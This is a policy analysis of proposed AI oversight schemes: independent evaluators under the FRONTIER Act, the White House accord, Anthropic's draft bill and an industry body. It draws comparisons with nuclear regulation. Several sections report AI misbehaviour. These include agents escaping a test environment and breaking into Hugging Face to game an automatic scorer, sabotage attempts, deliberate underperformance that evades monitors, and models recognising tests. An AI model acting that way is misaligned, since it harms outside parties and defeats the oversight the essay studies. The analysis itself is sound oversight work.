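The bill doesn't define independence, but it tells the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing evaluators' sources of funding. Any strict rule would seem to disqualify Accenture because of its commercial ties to Anthropic. METR is a harder case because its ties to AI company staff are social, and a rule that excluded everyone with such ties could leave very few people who know how to do the work.

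IVOs would also have to judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO that expected AI to cure many diseases could therefore accept a much larger risk than one that didn't, even if their tests gave identical results. The NRC isn't allowed to make this tradeoff when it decides what counts as adequate protection of the public. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the agency must set that minimum without regard to cost.

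An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence or if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This exception gives evaluators a good reason to report faults. It may also tempt them to protect themselves by recommending dozens of minor changes, which could obscure the important ones.

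Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, likes that the bill licenses competing evaluators and doesn't write one testing method into law. This is sensible while the methods are so immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. But if companies can choose among IVOs with different methods, they can choose the method most likely to pass them.

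### What the government and the public would read

A very large developer would have to give its IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could set reasonable security rules, and the IVO would have to report any important limit on what it saw. The company could place tighter limits on auditors doing the simpler yearly audit by stopping them from copying documents or taking notes. NRC inspectors read INPO's evaluations under similar restrictions.

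The IVO would report at least every six months, and it would send each report to the government and the company at the same time. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, but a company would have no such power over an IVO's report. What follows has a tight schedule:

| Days after the company receives the report | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 | The company tells the IVO how it is responding to the recommended fixes |
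| Up to 7 days after that | The IVO gives its opinion on whether the response is adequate |
| 30 | The company sends the government a summary with the IVO's opinion |
| 30 | The company publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report |

The company may redact only what it reasonably needs to, for listed reasons, which include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety but not embarrassment. It must describe and justify each redaction. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and can read the original. Journalists and researchers have no right to request this review.

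The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the IVO's opinion on the company's response. If an IVO later decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the government and the company within seven days, but the public has no right to that report either. A separate clause exempts assessment material from the Freedom of Information Act. The public could therefore learn in January that a company had a serious weakness, and wait until July to find out whether the company had acted on it. Publishing the opinion alongside the redacted report would be a small change and would seldom reveal a secret.

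Under the bill, GAO, whose auditors examined the NRC's use of INPO, would provide an outside check by reporting every year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were.

### Whether a company must fix what the reviewer finds

Penalties for a very large developer can reach $1 million per violation per day, but in the part of the bill that deals with IVOs, they are mostly for failing to cooperate. A company can be fined for not hiring an IVO, denying it access, missing a reporting deadline or misleading the government.

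Suppose an IVO finds that a company monitors its internal AI agents too loosely, and recommends a fix. The company replies on time that it will make a smaller change next year. The IVO calls this inadequate, and the company passes that opinion to the government, as required. The company has met all its obligations under that part of the bill, even though its monitoring has not improved.

The government would have a few other ways to force a repair. Every large developer must follow its own safety framework, and a court can fine a developer that doesn't or order it to comply. If the company had promised better monitoring, a court could enforce that promise. However, the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as the framework meets federal minimum requirements and the company publishes a justification for any major change. The risk of penalties also gives the company a reason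 to promise less.

The bill also requires the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". These rules might require developers to repair faults. But the phrase appears in a list of rules about evaluators, who are the only ones licensed, and breaking these rules isn't among the offences for which the bill allows developers to be fined. A court would probably have to settle what the phrase means.

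The strongest power is the emergency order. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict a model, including one used internally, for up to 45 days before making a full finding. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, and can demand a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

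This leaves out faults that are serious but not yet urgent. The corrosion at Davis-Besse took years, and for most of that time nobody would have called an accident imminent. The NRC could still have ordered a repair if it had understood what was happening. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could demand a new assessment to see whether a company had made the recommended changes, but would have no clear power to require them. Congress could fix this by letting the Under Secretary confirm a recommendation, give the company time to appeal, and fine it if it still didn't make the changes. The final decision would stay with an official, since few people would want a private evaluator to be able to give orders.

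Emergency orders would also become the only way for any part of the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would partly protect developers from the informal pressure that some have apparently faced since June. Officials could still cite other grounds, as the Pentagon did when it called Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### The company chooses and pays

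Under the bill, a very large developer "shall retain" an IVO, so the developer chooses who evaluates it. For the yearly audit, the bill bans payment that depends on the result and bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other. It has no such express rules for IVOs, whose work matters more, and leaves those rules to the Under Secretary.

A ban on payment by results is necessary but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an evaluator with a fixed fee still wants the company to hire it again. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officially recognized credit rating agencies competed for fees from the companies whose securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that corporate bond ratings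 became less accurate as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Competition among IVOs may likewise not improve their work.

The best evidence on remedies comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment there by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

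The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one helped. Anyone can check an auditor's chimney reading by measuring again, but there is no such simple check on an IVO's opinion that a company's safeguards are adequate. This makes it easier for an evaluator to slant a judgement without getting caught, so the case for removing the incentive to do so is, if anything, stronger in AI.

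Pooled funding would be fairly easy to add to the bill, which already charges large developers a fee to cover their registration. Congress could raise the fee and use it to pay IVOs. American reactor owners fund the NRC in much the same way. Anthropic favours pooled or government money.

Having the government assign reviewers would make them more independent, but an administration could use its power politically, sending friendly reviewers to companies it liked and hostile ones to companies it didn't. A lottery among qualified IVOs would avoid this, but it would need several IVOs with the skills and security to examine any of the largest developers, and there may not be that many for years. In a discouraging precedent from finance, the US Senate voted in 2010 to have a public board assign credit raters, but the final law only ordered a study, and the regulator never adopted the idea.

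Rotation limits how comfortable a reviewer and a company can get with each other. American law requires the partner in charge of a public company's financial audit to step aside after five years, and the NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. But rotation also loses knowledge. METR's later reviews of Anthropic were better informed than its earlier ones, and a rule that replaced the whole evaluating organisation every two years would lose much of what it had learned. Rotating the lead reviewer, as accountants do, seems better while evaluators are scarce.

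Liability is the remaining option, but the bill would shield evaluators from most of it. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO that assessed it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few competent groups would apply, because one successful lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any evaluator. But complete immunity for ordinary carelessness is hard to justify. Capping liability at several years of the evaluator's fees would still give it a financial reason to be careful.

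*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will start too late unless companies also keep records as events happen. The bill requires companies and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting material for five years, but it doesn't require a company to write down, at the time, why it released a model or ignored a warning. The cleaning record at Davis-Besse was wrong, so requiring such records would help only if reviewers also checked some of them against the facts.

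### State audit rules

States began trying to write audit rules before the federal bill. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a yearly outside audit of the developers it covered, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, the weaker law California adopted in 2025, requires large developers to say how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks but does not require an independent audit. Illinois addressed audits directly in SB 315.

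The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including outside audits. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue under the federal rules. The June draft of the bill would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version introduced in July sets no end date for the override.

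Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, defended uniform standards as better than a different law in every state. His argument is strong for audits in particular, because competent auditors are scarce and a company gains little safety from having several sets of them ask the same questions. But the federal system would start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first available one was licensed. If the department never licensed any, companies would never have to hire one, but the limits on state law would already apply. Congress could avoid this by leaving state audit rules in force until the first federal assessments were under way.

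A safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, but OpenAI endorsed the plan for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's support is weak evidence of how demanding the audits would be, because a company can sincerely want independent audits and also welcome a single federal law that replaces many state ones.

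### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is supposed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls. An independent committee of the board is then supposed to make sure that the company fixes any problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these terms and notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

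The accord, which Amodei called only "a start", is clearer on paper than the FRONTIER Act about repairs, because it gives a named group the job of seeing that they happen. But the group is part of the company, and nobody outside can penalise it for failing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. A board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously if it had been told about them.

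Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to be an evaluator, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep their promise with reviews of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins and independent checks on evaluators' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Her firm sells accredited AI reviews and would benefit from such requirements, but the gap she describes is real.

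Accreditation can show that an evaluator has trained staff, manages its conflicts of interest and follows its stated methods, but not that the methods work. An accredited firm could follow its procedures exactly and still be using a poor test for deception. The requirements may also suit large accounting and security firms, which already have the paperwork, and exclude small research groups that understand the models better. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both bring necessary skills. The FRONTIER Act would help combine them by letting an IVO subcontract specialised tests while remaining responsible for the result.

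### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department without needing a licence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Registration is quicker than licensing and gives officials less chance to exclude a reviewer they dislike, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether an evaluator is competent.

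Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting an imminent risk. The FRONTIER Act counts the 72 hours from when the evaluator decides that the risk exists, while Anthropic's draft counts them from when the evaluator completes its assessment. Under the draft, an evaluator who found something alarming in the first week of a three-month review could wait until the end of the review to report it.

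Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government would also have to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this problem, since it too would rule out other ways of restricting a model for the same reason. But it lets the Secretary act first and defend the order in court later, which matters when the danger is thought to be imminent.

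Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that by circulating a bill, a company shows what it would settle for. Anthropic did agree to rewrite the section that would override state laws, calling it "not precise enough".

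### An industry body under government supervision

Some proposals would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Members' fees pay for most of its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

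An AI version of INPO could pay salaries that the civil service can't match. Developers couldn't shop for a lenient reviewer because there would be only one. Unlike IVOs, it could punish a member for leaving a fault in place. Companies that refused to join could not operate, which would avoid INPO's difficulty with reactor startups.

The main objection is that a body for frontier AI might have only six members, each supplying a large share of its budget, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and none dominates it. Staff at the AI body would know that criticising a member could put much of their funding at risk. A government supervisor could reduce this problem by setting the fees and appointing most of the board. A private body's powers also have legal limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC could review the decision, because a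 private body probably can't have the final say on whether a company stays in business.

### How the designs compare with nuclear review

| Design | Who pays the reviewer | Who can make a company fix a fault | Nearest nuclear body |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act assessments | The developer, under rules still to be written | Unclear unless the company breaks its own framework | Neither the NRC nor INPO |
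| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Not applicable | The Secretary of Commerce | NRC |
| White House accord | The developer | The company's own board | Neither |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer may | A court, if the risk is imminent | Neither |
| FINRA-style body | All members, through fees | The body, with government review | INPO, with a regulator above it |

The emergency orders resemble the NRC's power to shut down a plant, and the six-monthly assessments come with some of the legal access the NRC has. But the NRC's inspectors work for the government, and a utility can't replace them. None of the designs has an equivalent of INPO's annual reading of grades or of the link between those grades and insurance premiums. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but not to inspect one another.

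IVOs more closely resemble the agencies that inspect nuclear pressure equipment. Companies that make reactor vessels and other pressure equipment under the American engineering code must hire and pay an accredited inspection agency, often part of an insurance company. The agency's inspector works at the factory and must approve the equipment before it can carry the official stamp. Inspectors check welds and steel against a published code that engineers have revised for decades, so a second inspector can usually tell whether the first was too lenient.

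## Whether the conditions behind nuclear review hold for AI

Private review of nuclear reactors developed under unusual conditions. Utilities gained little from one another's troubles, reviewers judged reactors that engineers understood fairly well and seldom changed, and a lesson from one plant usually applied to many others. AI developers work under very different conditions, so an AI version of INPO could be much weaker than the original.

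### Whether developers share a fate

Utilities rarely competed for customers and, as Rees argued, they feared that an accident at any plant could close them all. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, quote an industry saying that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". By May 2012, a little over a year after the Fukushima accident, every reactor in Japan had shut down, including those of companies that had no part in the accident.

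AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company which spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would pay for its next model. He notes that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases because it saw little sense in binding itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that OpenAI cut its testing time before release.

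A serious incident might change this, and one happened in July 2026. Several models that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. Even so, no regulator could stop every company's models, and OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, about six weeks after it admitted responsibility. If the incident damaged OpenAI's reputation, its rivals were as likely to gain customers as to lose them.

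The companies are cooperating despite competing with each other. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, described reports that the three companies want to launch a joint body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight of the body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Nobody has yet said how the body would enforce its standards.

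The six signatories of the White House accord have also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

INPO's history gives some reason for optimism, since it also began as a voluntary body, within months of an accident, and nobody in 1979 could have known it would work. But the utilities already answered to a regulator that could close their plants, and they did not profit when a neighbour's plant shut down. A few AI companies could agree on common standards fairly easily, but it is harder to see why one of them would help a rival meet those standards.

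### Pooled liability and a daily fine

Congress could try to create a shared fate among AI developers by law. A rule like the one in the Price-Anderson Act would make each large developer help pay for a catastrophe that any of them caused, so each would have a financial interest in how well its rivals monitor their models.

Thomas doubts that liability alone would be enough. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has little reason to worry about how much larger they could get, and no payment would make up for some of the harms that developers themselves warn about. Private insurers can't cover the shortfall. He reports that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. Cybersecurity insurers have recently improved their customers' security, but mostly by getting them to adopt old precautions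 such as installing updates promptly. An AI insurer could likewise insist that a company isolate its tests from the internet, but it would have much less idea how to tell whether a model was honest.

A pool would also leave out foreign developers. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said its new model, which anyone can download, was three to six months behind the leading ones. American companies would have no say over the safety of such a model, although an accident with it could turn the public against their models too. Pooled liability still looks like the best way to give developers a stake in one another's safety, if Congress could set the contributions high enough to influence developers and low enough for them to pay.

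Ordinary fines would matter much less. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for the largest developers. Fortune reported in November, from a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Over 92 days, that comes to about $185 million a day:

$1 million ÷ $185 million ≈ 0.5%

The NRC's maximum daily fine in 2025 was about 37% of a large reactor's daily revenue from electricity. Relative to revenue, that is roughly 70 times as large as the fine Anthropic would face for one violation. This comparison uses revenue rather than profit, and several violations at once would cost more, but even twenty would cost Anthropic only about 11% of its daily revenue.

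Blocking a model would cost its developer far more than a fine. If a 45-day emergency suspension cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue, it would lose about $830 million, compared with $45 million in fines for one violation over the same period. Some of the customers who stopped buying or went elsewhere might never come back. A developer would therefore have good reason to fear a suspension more than a fine, much as a utility fears a shutdown order.

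That threat could make a company more careful with its own models. It wouldn't make competitors care about that company's models, because an order against one company's model would leave the others free to sell theirs.

### How reactor reviewers put a number on a fault

Engineers who review a reactor can often estimate how much a fault matters. They rely on well-understood physics, written criteria and probabilistic risk assessment, which grew out of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, then trace the paths of equipment failures and human errors that could lead from each event to core damage. They estimate the chance of each failure, largely from records of similar equipment, multiply the chances along each path, and add the results.

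Here is one path, with made-up figures. A plant loses outside power once in 50 years on average, and then depends on two emergency diesel generators. Each generator fails 1 time in 50. Both fail together 1 time in 1,000, which is more often than coincidence would explain, because a single cause such as bad fuel can stop both. Staff fail to restore power in time on 1 occasion in 20. The yearly chance of core damage along this path is:

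0.02 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Suppose one generator has been broken for a year and nobody has noticed. The plant then has only one working generator, so the chance of having none rises to 1 in 50, and the yearly chance of core damage rises to 20 in a million. That is an increase of 19 in a million, which is a Yellow finding on the NRC's scale. If the generator had been broken for only a month, the increase would be a twelfth as large, about 1.6 in a million, and the finding would be White.

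The risk estimate is only as reliable as the list of accidents and the failure records behind it. Nobody compiling these lists gave much weight to acid eating through a reactor lid, which is partly why the NRC underestimated the risk at Davis-Besse. But reviewers who disagree about a result can at least argue about a particular number.

An AI reviewer could draw the same kind of diagram, in which a model attempts something harmful, the automatic monitor misses it, and the staff miss it. Assigning a probability to each step would be difficult. AISI's finding that Mythos Preview continued a sabotage attempt in 7% of cases came from an artificial situation, so it can't serve as the probability of the first step. The reviewer also can't safely treat the steps as independent, because a model that can plan sabotage may also be able to hide it from the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)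 reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. The company also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor, so this result shows what the model can do under instruction but is little evidence of what it would choose to do.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Two of them advised the US government on AI, one at the National Security Agency and one at NIST. The three complain that benchmarks become outdated as models improve, that testers don't report the uncertainty in their results, and that a model's certificate means little once the model changes. They would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and would say openly that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

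AI reviewers have some advantages over nuclear reviewers. Researchers could destroy only a few reactors in tests, whereas a tester can run the same model thousands of times and record every attempt. Some AI tests also have clear results, such as whether a model retrieved the hidden text in a hacking exercise. Reviewers can therefore say a good deal about cyber capabilities and how easily people can get around safeguards, but their evidence on misalignment is much weaker.

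Nuclear regulators also once lacked good methods for assessing risk. They licensed commercial reactors for well over a decade before anyone had done a thorough risk assessment, and compensated with wide safety margins and strong containment buildings. AI developers could take the same approach by isolating their models more strictly than the known risks seem to require. But they would have to do this before they had risk estimates to justify the expense, while competing with companies that might not do the same.

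### Models that can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the shortage of good tests worse.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent measurement in *EvalDetectBench*, a project of AISI and the research group LASR Labs. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They then asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. A model's score is roughly the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

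The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones, so the problem appears to be growing. But the experiment only measured whether models could tell the difference when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then behave differently.

Some evaluators already consider models' awareness of being evaluated serious enough to affect their conclusions. In February 2026 Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Ivanov gives the model's evaluation awareness as one of the reasons in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. In May Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet seen, according to its *Scheming research*.

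The evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. Of the runs in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning showed that it suspected a test, 24% were unsafe, compared with 39% of its other runs. The model may have behaved better because it thought it was being watched, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may have both looked like tests and made it more cautious. In one run, a model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of awareness on outcomes.

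*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence on both sides. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that saying they are being tested has little effect on what models do. But Hua and colleagues had already trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, which shows that such behaviour is possible. When they adjusted the model's internal activity, it behaved in the test as it did with real users.

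This last result suggests a remedy, but testers can use it only if they have access to the model's internals. Apollo Research asks developers for this access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Apollo would benefit from getting it, but it has already turned down an assessment because its tests were unreliable, so it is probably sincere about needing better ones.

Tests can also fail to predict behaviour for more ordinary reasons, such as a narrow scope or different operating conditions. On 9 July 2026 Apollo reported no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. That same week, Sol was one of the models breaking into Hugging Face. The incident doesn't contradict Apollo's statement, which compared Sol with other models and concerned a particular kind of deception. The agents in the incident had far more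 computing time than customers can buy, lacked the usual safeguards and faced tasks that may have been impossible, and an unreleased OpenAI research prototype led the attack. But Apollo's result gave readers no warning of what Sol could do in those conditions.

The software around a model matters too. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, gave three leading models the same added instructions for helping users verify answers. One model improved as far as the scale allowed and another didn't change. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with another. In September, OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

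A good test result is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a pump, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A bad result usually gives a reviewer something to investigate, although a model might also misbehave because it detects that a simulation has no consequences.

### Reviews that last longer than the models

The NRC's technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming took 18 months, which was fast for the agency. Between December 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI released new models every four to eleven weeks, or about every 53 days on average. At that pace, it would release roughly ten more models during an 18-month review.

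| Review | Time |
|---|---|
| NRC's technical review of TerraPower's reactor | 18 months |
| Reports by licensed evaluators under the FRONTIER Act | At least every 6 months |
| Early government access under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days |
| Review before release, as Google DeepMind's chief executive proposed in July 2026 | Up to 30 days |
| Apollo's access to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release | 12 days |

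Even a short review can find a serious flaw. AISI's experts took six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and it worked on every harmful request they tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not verify the final version before OpenAI released the model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Checking the fix may be the slow part of a review, and it is the part a company in a hurry is most likely to cut.

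A proper review is possible even when AI companies release models quickly. A reactor needs a long review partly because it is hard to change once built. An AI company can change a model's safeguards overnight or withdraw the model from sale, unless it has let people download it. A 30-day review would delay each model by a month without reducing the number released, because the company could train the next model during the review. If every developer faced the same delay, none would lose ground to the others.

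Reviewing models only before release would still miss what happens inside the company. The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was for internal use only, so a review triggered by a public release would never have covered it. A model may also help build its successor months before outsiders see either. Nuclear power has no real equivalent, since a company can't load fuel and run a reactor for its own purposes while the NRC considers the application.

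*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that outside assessors should search a model's training records for worrying behaviour and keep monitoring the model once a company starts to use it, because some behaviour may appear only in situations that neither the training nor the tests included. Such monitoring would require something like METR's continuing presence at Anthropic.

Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing AI companies at several speeds. Auditors would do periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture and how it makes decisions. A major release or incident would trigger an extra review, and automatic checks would continuously monitor things that can change quickly. The NRC already does something similar, with a long licensing review, special inspections after an event and resident inspectors on site. Matching reviews to the pace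 of change is sensible, but the automatic checks would need reliable tests, which reviewers mostly don't have for misalignment.

### What developers tell one another

When an event occurs at one nuclear plant, INPO shares the lessons with all the others. The closest equivalent in AI is a March 2025 agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share some safety information in confidence. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

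The agreement is voluntary and deliberately narrow, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build weapons or acting autonomously

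Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, which includes safety research and designing better tests.

The Frontier Model Forum says the information has led to concrete improvements at member companies. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions collections of jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The Forum doesn't say in either document how many reports its members have exchanged, or describe any fault that one company fixed because of another's warning. INPO is secretive too, but it has at least disclosed how many reports plants were sending it and how soon they must send them.

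Jailbreaks are easy to share because every company faces the same attackers and loses little by warning the others about a trick that works on everyone's models. A developer would have more reason to stay quiet if it discovered that part of its training method makes models more deceptive. Its rivals would want to know, but to explain the problem, the developer might have to reveal how it trains its models, and it would be admitting a fault in its own product. The Forum's categories might be broad enough to cover such a finding, but the developer would not have to share it, and the other members would not have to act on it.

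Compulsion also has drawbacks. The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear that sharing will lead to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from the incident reports that a law might require, and thinks near misses mostly belong in the voluntary channel. INPO made much the same argument about candour, and some engineers probably would say less if a regulator were listening. But near misses may be the most useful events for outsiders to know about, as the NRC's published analyses of precursors show. A law could require a short public notice of a serious near miss and leave the detailed discussion to the companies.

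The Forum's channel also doesn't reach everyone who needs it. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and signed the White House accord, isn't a member, and neither are the leading Chinese developers. The Forum planned in 2026 to try sharing with other AI companies first and to build further channels to governments and other interested groups as needed. For now, member companies may use the information for their own safety research, but a university researcher trying to make models more honest gets nothing from it directly.

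Nuclear engineers outside the industry could read far more about reactor safety than outside researchers can read about the safety of frontier AI. Government laboratories published much of their reactor research, including tests of emergency cooling, and plants' reports to the NRC on significant events were public.

The Hugging Face incident is a good example of the benefits of publication. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a joint team from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, all later published detailed reports, which any developer or researcher could read without joining an organisation. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that no single company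 working in secret would solve AI safety (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Openness is good for Delangue's business, but in this case it also helped others.

### Checking a claim and repeating an experiment

Confidential review and open replication are both useful, but they catch different mistakes. A confidential reviewer can check whether a company's evidence supports its claim, while in open replication another team repeats the work with its own methods to see whether it gets the same result.

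*EvalDetectBench* shows how replication can reveal flaws in a method. An earlier group had published its method for measuring evaluation awareness and the records it used, and Li and colleagues found two problems when they built on that work. The earlier group had asked every model the same questions, although questions that worked well with one model could work badly with another. It had also taken its real-use records from a mixture of models without adjusting for how natural each model's writing looks. Which model wrote a record accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores and could change which models ranked highest.

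A confidential reviewer who checked the earlier group's calculations might well have found them correct. Li and colleagues discovered the problems because they tried different questions and models. They have published their method and data, so others can now look for mistakes in their work. AISI has also described the methods behind its sabotage tests, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026).

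Replication isn't always possible or safe. An outside team can't repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody should publish a working method for making a biological weapon so that others can confirm it. Some facts are known only inside one company. If a developer says it monitored every agent last month, the only way to check is to let somebody look at the records.

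The METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face incident made good use of private access to about 1,300 records from OpenAI, which included the agents' private reasoning. The reviewers found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could persuade the scorer that they had earned the answers honestly. Many news reports had said that the agents attacked to steal the answers, and outsiders could hardly have worked out the real reason. A company trying to prevent a repeat needs to know it, because hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't have removed the agents' reason for attacking.

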